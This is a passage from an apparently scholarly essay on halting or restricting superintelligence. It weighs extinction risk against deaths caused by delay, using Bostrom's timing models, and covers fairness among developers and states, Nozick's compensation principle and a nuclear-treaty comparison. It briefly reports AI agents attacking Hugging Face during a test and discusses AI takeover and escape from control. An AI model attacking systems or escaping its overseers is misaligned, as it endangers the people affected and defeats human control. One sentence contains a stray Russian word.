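| Year of halt | Risk at end of year (from 10%) | Reduction that year | Reduction that year (from 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4 points | 0.4 points |
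| 2 | 4% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 3% | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| 6 | 2.25% | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |

If each year of a halt must cut the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, the halt should last three years when the risk starts at 10% and should not begin when it starts at 1%. If each year must cut the risk by only 0.1 points, the halt should last five years when the risk starts at 10% and two years when it starts at 1%, though a third year would break even. A better alternative would shorten the halt. If licensing alone could bring the risk from 10% down to 4%, only the later rows would count in favor of a halt, which would last one year instead of three at the 0.75-point threshold and three years instead of five at the 0.1-point threshold.

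The calculation treats the halt as fully effective and ignores the developers' rights. Including those rights would shorten the halt somewhat, because infringing a right requires benefits that exceed the harms, not just equal them. The calculation also assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence. Someone who thinks the risk will stay at 50% however long we wait has a reason never to build it, but the calculation leaves that reason out because it compares one year with the next.

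### When a restriction may end

Some supporters of restriction want to keep it in place until there is a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. Carlsmith thinks such high absolute standards can mislead people, because at some point another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. He prefers rules that apply afresh at each new level of capability, with regulators weighing the benefits and drawbacks of moving to the next. The standards might have to change if, for example, secret projects were catching up with the approved ones.

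The opposing view is that irreversible harm calls for an absolute standard, because a government that waits too long can correct its mistake next year, but nobody can correct extinction. A declaration from a conference on European seas, which Sunstein quotes as an example of strong precaution, states that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

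The risk of irreversible harm justifies requiring more evidence before building superintelligence than before launching an ordinary product, but it doesn't justify requiring certainty, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. A nuclear war during the halt could be as final as a disaster caused by AI, and patients could die waiting for a cure. The "broad scientific consensus" in the Statement on Superintelligence is defensible if it means the kind of agreement engineers reach about aircraft, which doesn't require proof or unanimity. If it means that no serious scientist may still object, a few dissenters could prolong the halt indefinitely.

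More's principle usefully includes a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit a restriction after conditions have had time to change. A halt could expire after, say, two years unless the government showed that the danger remained and that further delay was reducing it. Developers would still have to make a safety case for each dangerous step, but the government could not prolong the halt by doing nothing.

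### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

LeCun's estimate is the lowest on the list, yet a 0.01% chance of killing 8 billion people still amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Including future generations makes the numbers absurd. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation. A government that reasoned like this could justify confiscating every home computer in the hope of stopping one dangerous experiment. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon gets Pascal's wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of receiving it seems worth the money. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept the conclusions of such calculations, however extreme.

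Supporters of restriction mostly don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. The medians in the recent surveys run from 2% to 10%, and it wouldn't be fanatical to refuse to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. Remote possibilities can also count against restriction, since there is a minute chance that a ban would prevent the one invention that could have saved humanity from something else. Without evidence favouring one remote possibility over the other, neither supports a policy.

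Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such a man doesn't worry about. This would justify dismissing the mugger's claim, but it would also let anyone get a large danger ignored by dividing it into risks that each fall below the threshold. The necessity test is more reliable here. Confiscating home computers would add almost nothing to the protection that controls on large data centres already give. Counting trillions of future people doesn't change this, because the milder measure protects them almost as well.

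The objection still applies to anyone who would maintain a halt until the risk reached zero. As safety research lowered the estimated probability of disaster, they would have to rely more on its size and less on its likelihood, until their argument resembled Pascal's wager.

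## People who would lose benefits through delay

A halt that lasted until the risk reached zero would burden many people who have nothing to do with AI. A woman with motor neurone disease may not care which company builds the most capable system, but she has good reason to care whether it arrives in three years or in thirty. The objection on her behalf is:

1. Safe superintelligence would cure diseases and lengthen lives.
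2. Restricting developers would delay it.
3. Some people would therefore die who would otherwise have lived.
4. A government that imposed the delay would wrong those people.

Forecasts can be evidence that delay would lead to deaths, but not that it would wrong anyone. More people may also die if a city builds a school instead of buying more ambulances, but few would say that the city wronged those who died.

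### Surgery and the 97% figure

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed attempt to weigh the lives at stake. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill her, but without it she may have only months to live. He rejects the comparison between AI development and Russian roulette because people who give up superintelligence will still die of disease and old age, as most of the 170,000 people who die each day already do. Whether and when the patient should have surgery depends on how quickly she is getting worse, how much better her life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Unlike the patient, the people AI might kill have not been asked whether to take the risk, but Bostrom considers only whether the gamble would be good for them.

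He takes a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people already alive. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill 8 billion people, and it makes no further difference that their descendants would never be born.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person 40 more years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that risk for ever would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 whenever x is below about 97%.

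Most of that 97% comes from the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A critic in the online discussion of the paper pointed out that, since Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, the same arithmetic favours killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what would be acceptable, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance. This is reasonable, but it means that life expectancy can't settle whether a launch is acceptable either. The critic added that the massacre would at least leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think gambling on a launch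 is worse.

### How long to wait

Few supporters of restriction want to give up superintelligence for ever, so the more useful models are the ones that allow waiting. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch (1 in 40) and that this falls to 1 in 1,400 afterwards. Safety research reduces the risk from launching by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting therefore makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. In his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

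(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The delays in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
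|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk of launching is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly helps, waiting achieves little. It is harder to accept that the formula would favour launching a system with a 69% chance of killing everyone if research reduced the risk by only 1% a year.

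Bostrom then adds refinements, some of which lengthen the best delay and some of which shorten it. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in the basic model is eight months. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the delay grows to 2.6 years, because the later centuries of a long life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. And if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the delay becomes 1.1 years.

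In another model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a system is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. Progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slows for a long time. The best plan is often to get a system ready quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as Bostrom puts it. If researchers can also test the system, the best date depends on the results, with deployment soon after it passes and further delay if it keeps failing.

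This counts against a compute cap or a research ban today, and in favour of someone having the power to hold back a finished system. A deployment licence would suit this argument well, though Bostrom doubts regulators could write precise enough criteria. But his models put all the danger at the moment of launch, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, hurrying to build it and then pausing is more dangerous than in his models. He acknowledges there may be no single moment of launch, but expects the same considerations to apply.

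### What a year's delay must achieve

A simpler calculation shows what drives these results. Carlsmith's yearly death rate is 0.75%, or about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, 60 million more people would die during a year's delay. But if research during that year lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, and the delay would be worthwhile. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.75 percentage points.

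This calculation doesn't include the initial risk, although campaigners on both sides usually argue mostly about that. If the risk is 50% now and will still be 50% next year, people now alive gain nothing by waiting. But if a year's work would cut the risk from 5% to 3%, it would save 160 million lives in expectation, more than twice as many as the delay would lose.

The 0.75% death rate also casts doubt on Bostrom's short delays, which assume a rate more than three times as high. Carlsmith suspects that the higher rate is wrong in a way that matters. It assumes that people with an average of 40 years left die at a steady rate, so that 22% of those now alive would be dead within ten years. At the current rate, about 7% would be, because most living people are fairly young and their deaths are several decades away. If we use 0.75% in Bostrom's basic formula, the best delay for a risk that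 starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less if we allow for today's population growing older. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best delay rises only from 2.6 years to 4.4.

Delay is also easier to justify if the benefits of superintelligence are smaller. If it would prevent only a third of deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million preventable deaths, and would need to cut the risk by just 0.25 percentage points to make up for them. In Bostrom's formula, with progress of 10% a year, the risk at which to launch would fall from 19% to about 6% if successful AI raised average remaining life to 60 years instead of 1,400.

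Delaying superintelligence could cause deaths even if its benefits would arrive slowly. If new cures would take ten years to reach patients, developing superintelligence a year later would also delay the cures by a year, and people they could have saved would die in that extra year. Fewer people would die because of the delay if people could use the halt to do some of the slow work, such as building factories and organising clinical trials, or if the cures would have come without superintelligence.

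Bostrom grants that if we became confident that a breakthrough against ageing would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us would live to see it. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which critics thought a strange omission from a paper about saving the living. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The MIRI draft would exempt narrow applications, so a government could fund medical AI during a halt and reduce the harm to the sick.

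### Who would want to hurry

Delay affects people very differently, which an average doesn't show. An 80-year-old with heart failure may lose their only chance to benefit from superintelligence if the launch is ten years away, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, in line with many theories of justice, the best delay is even shorter.

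Bostrom considers the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more of it. This view would favour the young, who have more to lose if a launch goes wrong. Bostrom thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Old people evidently value their lives more than younger people tend to assume, and any defence of delay has to count their deaths fully.

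People who would lose benefits through delay might still not choose Bostrom's gamble. His models measure a person's interests by the length and quality of her own life. He recognises that people also care about each other, but argues that this roughly cancels out, since grandparents would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young would want an earlier one for their parents'. Häggström objects that this covers only people who are already alive, so it leaves out his own concern for later generations. He считает it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he does not favour a paternalism that would risk everyone's death to lengthen their lives. Carlsmith adds that if the models were right about our interests, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but they aren't, and it isn't clear that they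 are mistaken.

In the online discussion, Bostrom defended his focus on people alive today by pointing out that voters and governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. But someone can spend nearly all her money on her own family and still think the end of humanity would be much worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Governments also do some planning for future people, such as planning to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

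### The limits Bostrom sets

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. Nobody controls the launch date, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving underground or into the military. Most of these objections are practical.

One danger on his list is that a short moratorium becomes permanent. He says this might happen because the officials who decide are rarely very old or very ill, so waiting suits them. By the time they are old, younger officials have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. A halt that expired unless officials renewed it would guard against this.

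Häggström thinks the disclaimers are not enough to excuse Bostrom. Bostrom made his name partly by arguing that the far future matters enormously, and now he has published the case for speed while leaving the far future to later work. If anyone calls the conclusion reckless, he can say that he was only calculating what one view implies. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Others made the same charge in the online discussion, and Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one of several views in a "moral parliament" and thinks it worth working out what each implies, as his earlier papers did for the opposite view.

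The defence is fair as philosophy, where it is normal to study one assumption at a time. But he states without qualification in his abstract that superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, and a busy official may read only the abstract. Anyone who cites the 97% figure as a reason not to restrict developers is misusing it.

### Future generations and AI successors

If humanity survives, many trillions of people may live after us. Extinction would prevent all those lives, whereas a year's delay would only postpone the benefits to them. If AI were the only threat, counting future people would justify waiting for almost any reduction in risk. But Carlsmith puts the risk from other threats at 0.1% a year. If superintelligence would remove that risk, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to help future generations.

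Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people here would be a glaring moral omission, and giving them weight strengthens his case for an idealised delay of several years. His main worry about such a delay is that the world might become more dangerous in the meantime, for example if existing AI made biological weapons easier to produce. He also thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

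Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that the appeal to future generations is less impartial than it seems. In his reconstruction, the usual case for delay starts from the claim that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while faster progress would only make that value arrive slightly sooner. Since delay makes extinction by AI less likely, it would then be worth almost any loss to people now alive. This looks like utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible.

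Barnett replies that an AI takeover differs from an asteroid strike because AI systems that replaced humanity could go on to build a civilisation of their own, while an asteroid might leave nothing behind. If they were conscious, a utilitarian should care about their well-being as much as ours. Anyone who still thinks nearly everything would be lost must value the human species for its own sake, which Barnett calls speciesist. He compares this replacement to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next.

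He accepts that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But he thinks that if the distant future would be about equally good either way, the interests of people now alive should decide the matter, and that they would do better with faster AI unless the risk is high. As an example, he says speed is the sensible personal choice if the risk is below 15%. That threshold has the problem described earlier, because the choice should depend on how much a delay would lower the risk.

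Barnett's point about successors greatly affects the calculation. Let v be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a fraction of the value of a human future. If the long-term future outweighs everything else, a year's delay is worthwhile when the cut in AI risk times (1 − v) exceeds 0.1 points. The table includes the earlier results for comparison.

| What counts | Cut in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay |
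|---|---|
| Present lives, if AI would prevent all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Present lives, if AI would prevent a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| The long-term future, if AI successors are worth nothing | 0.1 points |
| The same, if they are worth half as much as a human future | 0.2 points |
| The same, if they are worth nine-tenths as much | 1 point |
| The same, if they are worth just as much | No cut is enough |

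If AI successors would be as good as we are, an AI takeover would not make the long-term future worse, but a nuclear war that killed everyone before superintelligence existed would leave no successors. A consistent utilitarian who believed this would oppose almost any delay, because it would allow more time for such a war.

Barnett admits that a utilitarian could still favour delay if AI systems would not be conscious, would suffer, or would pursue worse goals than ours. But he objects that supporters of delay seldom argue for any of these. One reader answered that he had not shown the opposite either. We don't know whether AI successors would be worth more or less than us, and this uncertainty favours waiting. People who survive can still create successors later, once they know more about machine consciousness, whereas a takeover can't be undone.

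Barnett's conclusion is also less damaging than it sounds, because most people aren't utilitarians. A mother who wants her grandchildren to inherit the Earth hasn't miscalculated total well-being. The argument that developers violate people's rights by endangering them doesn't depend on the value of the species or the distant future either.

Patients have a stronger kind of complaint than future people or AI successors, because patients already exist and can lose their lives. Someone who never exists can't be worse off for it, so neither future people nor AI successors have a claim to be brought into existence. If they count, it is because their lives would be good.

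### Does delay wrong the people who die?

Many philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy person to give their organs to five patients, but she may let one patient die while she treats five others. If delaying AI only allows people to die, it is easier to justify than building a system that might kill them. Giving deaths caused by AI twice the weight of deaths from delay would halve the break-even point to 0.375 points.

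A restriction resembles stopping a rescuer, so it doesn't fit neatly into either killing or letting die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan described a man who jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him, even though he dies from the fall. If the firefighter moves his own net to catch two other people, he only lets the man die. By this reasoning, a company that pauses its own work lets people die, while a government that forces it to pause is closer to the enemy, though its motive is different.

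In McMahan's example, though, the net is already in place, whereas nobody has yet invented the cures. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper said that a cancer patient could sue the factory that poisoned him, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. Another answered that someone who held a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation would certainly harm the patient. Both seem right about their own cases. The surgeon has a particular patient and a treatment that works, whereas a training run might eventually help people nobody can name. Their complaint is weaker because the help might never arrive, not because they are anonymous, since hijacking a shipment of vaccines also harms strangers. Shutting down a system that already treats patients is therefore much harder to justify than refusing permission for a new training run.

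A government that prevents a rescue may still not wrong anyone. In Foot's example, the five people have no claim to a rescue that would kill a man trapped on the road. They can claim only the help that others could properly give.

With AI, the help would come from an activity that puts other people at risk. A factory might make the only drug for a fatal disease but have some chance of exploding and destroying the town around it. Closing the factory would wrong the patients if that chance is one in a million a year, but they have no claim to keep it open if the chance is one in ten. Between those extremes, the number of patients matters, and so does whether someone could build a safer factory in time. The patients' need can help make the risk acceptable, so it belongs in the decision about whether the factory may operate. If the answer is still no after their need has been weighed, treating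 their deaths as a separate wrong would be double counting.

Drug regulation is the closest everyday parallel to delaying AI. In 2007 an American appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. Many people find that decision harsh. AIDS activists had earlier won quicker access to experimental treatments after protesting at the US Food and Drug Administration in 1988. Their argument was powerful because they were mainly asking to risk their own lives. Patients waiting for superintelligence can't make the same argument, since a system that escaped control would kill other people too.

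If a halt is justified, then, it doesn't wrong the people who die during it. But they would have a legitimate complaint if it also stopped medical AI that posed no such danger, or if it continued once further delay no longer made anyone much safer. A government that closed frontier laboratories could spend more on ordinary medical research, which would help some of the patients affected by the delay.

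## Fair shares of the burden among developers and among states

A founder might accept that a government may close laboratories to protect the public, and still object when it closes hers and leaves a competitor's open. Her complaint is about fairness, and it can succeed even if the complaint that restrictions violate developers' freedom fails. A driver who was speeding has no case against speed limits, but he has a strong case against the police in his town if they stop only black drivers.

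If the police stop only some of the drivers who speed, they could correct the unfairness by stopping all of them or none. Unfairness therefore doesn't show that developers should be free to build. If a licensing law favours Google over a start-up, legislators can correct that by being stricter with Google. It may also be fair for a law to bind one company and spare another, because the first is more dangerous or can more easily afford the cost.

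### The $500 million line

Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, relies on both reasons. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California and New York use the same revenue threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

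In Illinois, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay a share of the regulator's costs and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

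The limit on operations is a rough measure of danger. The revenue threshold measures whether a company can afford to comply; low revenue doesn't make its model any safer. If the framework and the audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold, but only 0.01% for a company that takes in $50 billion. Fixed costs like these are one reason established companies sometimes welcome regulation. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting small companies from the expensive duties, so the common charge that safety laws protect incumbents doesn't apply to its law.

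The exemption creates a different unfairness. A company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised money on roughly those terms. If such a company trained a model as dangerous as OpenAI's, it could escape the audit, and OpenAI could fairly ask why. Spending on computing would be a better measure than revenue of whether a company can pay an auditor. New York's law uses such a test, covering only models whose computing cost more than $100 million. But as computing gets cheaper, an equally dangerous model could cost less than that.

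A fixed limit on operations has the opposite problem, because more developers exceed it every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law meant for a few very rich companies may eventually cover many ordinary ones.

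Developers who publish their weights can write the same reports as other developers, but they can't monitor or recall copies that other people have downloaded. A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down its model would therefore apply to all of them but effectively forbid open weights. This is unfair if the model is harmless, because the requirement burdens the publisher heavily and protects nobody. But if the model is dangerous, the inability to recall it is part of the danger, so the publisher has no grounds to complain about being treated differently.

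Illinois' Act is also unclear about people who adapt open models. It counts the computing operations used in the original training together with any later fine-tuning. A small company that downloaded a very large model and spent $1,000 adjusting it might therefore qualify as a frontier developer. That would be excessive for a company that taught the model to summarise insurance claims, though perhaps not for one that removed the model's safeguards.

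The Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ operations doesn't affect academics, since no university is likely to reach it soon. The MIRI draft treaty would affect them because its limits are much lower. A university over the chip limit would have to accept the same monitoring as a large company, but the company probably already employs many engineers who can deal with inspectors.

### What established companies would keep

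A cap on new training favours incumbents much more than an audit does. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing AI, so a company that had trained a model above the cap could keep selling it after the law stopped anyone from training a rival. New York City similarly limited the number of taxi licences in 1937. Licences that had cost drivers $10 were selling for more than $1 million by 2014.

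The start-up's complaint is fair, but it doesn't give the company a right to do the dangerous training. The government could instead tax the incumbents' windfall, or make them license their models to competitors at a regulated price. Open models already reduce the problem, because a newcomer can download one trained above the cap and build a business on it.

The choice is harder if a government permits a few large projects and refuses the rest. A lottery would give newcomers an equal chance but might permit a careless company to build, and an auction would favour the rich. Choosing by the quality of each project's safety case is better, because safety is the reason for restricting anyone. This would still favour companies whose staff already know how to write a safety case, so the regulator could publish examples and pay for a newcomer's first attempt.

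### Nozick's principle of compensation

If a restriction treats someone unfairly and she can't get permission to proceed, she may want compensation instead. The best-known argument for compensating her is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asks why we should forbid risky acts instead of allowing them and requiring people to pay for any damage. One reason is that we fear some harms even when we know we will be compensated. A man who hears that someone may break his arm, and will then pay him $500 more than enough to make up for it, is still afraid. Another reason is that no payment can make up for some injuries, and a third is that whoever causes the damage may be unable to pay. All three reasons apply to human extinction, so Nozick's premises support forbidding an AI project that seriously risks it.

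He then considers the person who has to stop. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and forbidding him to drive might not prevent a single accident. We forbid it because we can't tell in advance which drivers will have a seizure at the wheel. Nozick asks, "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" In a society that depends on cars, he will need taxis or a chauffeur. The argument is:

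1. The forbidden act might never have harmed anyone.
2. Other people forbid it to make themselves safer.
3. The prohibition leaves the person at a disadvantage compared with people in a normal situation.
4. Those who gained the safety should therefore make up the disadvantage.

The duty to pay also discourages excessive prohibitions. If people value the extra safety less than the compensation they would owe for the disadvantage a ban imposes, they won't be willing to pay, and the act stays legal, which Nozick thinks is the right result.

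Nozick limits the principle severely. If I stop someone from playing Russian roulette on me, I don't have to pay him. A factory's neighbors don't have to pay its owner for giving up a dangerous process either. Nozick first tries to explain this by applying the principle only to important activities that nearly everyone does, such as driving. But playing roulette can also be described as having fun, and using the dangerous process as earning a living, so the result depends on how we describe the act. He then turns to whether the restriction puts someone at a disadvantage. The factory owner earns less than he would have, but he isn't at a disadvantage because he can still use safe processes like everyone else. Someone who had no other way to earn a living might be.

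Even when people must pay compensation, they need to cover only the disadvantage, which may be less than the whole loss. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield describes a woman who loves hunting down people who have wronged her. If a state forbids private revenge, it must offer her protection at a reasonable price, but it owes her nothing for the lost thrill. Handfield concludes that Nozick must have in mind an objective standard that ignores how much a particular person enjoyed the activity. He also calls Nozick's admitted lack of a theory of disadvantage a rather serious shortcoming.

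If a government orders a frontier laboratory to stop, its owners are in much the same position as the factory owner, since they can still sell existing models and build safer products. They may lose billions, but that isn't a disadvantage in Nozick's sense. They might argue instead that they built their data centres under laws that allowed it. People who rely on the law deserve notice of a change, and perhaps time to adapt, but AI investors have had plenty of warning. As Scher and colleagues note, OpenAI's chief executive has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

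A start-up that never gets permission to begin loses only what it hoped to gain. If nobody may do large training runs, its founder is in the same position as everyone else and has no claim to compensation. But if the established companies may continue, she is worse off than they are through no fault of her own. Nozick's comparison with the normal situation then supports her claim, though she would do better to ask for a fair chance at a licence than for money.

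Most of the laboratory's employees could find other jobs. A researcher who had spent 15 years in a field closed by a ban might not find another job in research. She resembles the person who has lost the only way to earn a living. Paying 10,000 such people $200,000 each would cost $2 billion a year, which a large government could easily afford. It would also make secret projects less tempting. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union and Japan funded a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad.

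### Paying people to stop endangering others

Many people think that someone who endangers others deserves no compensation for stopping. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted slave owners £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. We now find this appalling because the owners never had a right to what they gave up. Endangering people is not the same as enslaving them, but if frontier developers are violating other people's rights, the public shouldn't have to pay them to stop either. Payment might also encourage other companies to start dangerous projects.

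Nozick considers a general form of this objection: either we have a right to forbid an act and needn't compensate the people we stop, or we have no such right and shouldn't forbid it. He replies that we may have a right to forbid something only if we compensate them. That seems correct about the driver with epilepsy, since he may be harmless and we stop him because we don't know whether he is.

Australia's gun laws followed the same reasoning. After a man killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the government banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns. Nearly all the owners had harmed nobody, and the public, which wanted to be safer, paid for the buyback through a temporary tax.

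The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different developers. A company that trains the most capable models in the world is a likely source of the danger, so it should get nothing for stopping. A university group that exceeds a chip limit is probably harmless and has a good claim to compensation. The best form may be free computing time in a monitored facility, so that it can still do its experiments. It is not obvious what companies a little behind the frontier deserve, because the danger they pose is hard to judge.

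### Freezing the lead among states

The United States and China are not close to agreeing to halt AI development and persuading other countries to join. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement included even this.

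The limits in the MIRI draft would be the same for every country. But the leading countries would keep the models they had already trained, most of the data centres, and the people who know how to train frontier systems. They would also at first hold the only two seats on the Executive Council. If the halt ended, they would probably resume development ahead of everyone else.

This is a real advantage, but it already exists without a halt. If there were no halt, most countries would still not catch up with the leaders, and might fall further behind. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their proposal, since the halt would keep the United States from extending it. The complaint about freezing the lead is therefore strongest from a country that could realistically reach the frontier in the next decade, such as India or South Korea. Malawi has no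 real prospect of building superintelligence with or without a halt. It has more reason to worry about whether its hospitals would get good medical AI and whether anyone would listen to its views.

### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, openly divides states into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections.

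The non-nuclear states got two main promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries that can share equipment and knowledge to doing so. Article VI requires all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, so the inequality was, at least on paper, meant to be temporary.

India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it, objecting that it stopped new countries from getting the bomb while the five existing nuclear powers continued to build more. Indian governments had long called for universal disarmament, so they accepted that nuclear weapons could be restricted, but they held that the five had no right to restrict India and exempt themselves. In 1998, after India tested several weapons, its senior diplomat Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid".

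Defenders of the treaty reply that unequal rules can benefit everyone, including the countries with the worse position. Brazil and Argentina are each safer if the other has no bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now. A non-nuclear country has good reason to sign if the alternative is a world with 25 nuclear powers, even if it resents the five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

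This is a strong argument for having the treaty but a weaker one for its inequality, whose defenders must also show that less unequal rules would not have worked as well. That was plausible in 1968, because the five nuclear states would never have signed a treaty requiring them to disarm at once. It became less plausible with each decade in which they kept their weapons. They have cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of them has come close to giving up its whole arsenal.

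A halt on the MIRI model would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in the most important respect, because it would stop everyone, the United States as much as India, from pursuing superintelligence. But the draft is less generous about benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and applying economic sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary. This access would be an inducement offered by the coalition, whereas Article IV of the nuclear treaty recognises a right. A country that depended on the access could lose it after a quarrel with Washington or Beijing.

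The nuclear comparison is much more damaging to a plan in which one country restricts everyone else and continues its own development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher reject it as too dangerous. They also list breaking international norms among its drawbacks, and international legitimacy among the advantages of a coordinated halt. Such a project would be like a nuclear treaty with one nuclear power and no Article VI, the commitment to pursue disarmament negotiations. Even a country that accepted every argument about the risk could refuse to join, because American development would still pose that risk.

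### Chips for some

Chip export controls have a similar problem because the country that imposes them doesn't restrict its own developers in the same way. The United States already limited sales of its best chips to China, and in November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the same computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), justified the rule on national security grounds and said it also wanted to promote American technology around the world.

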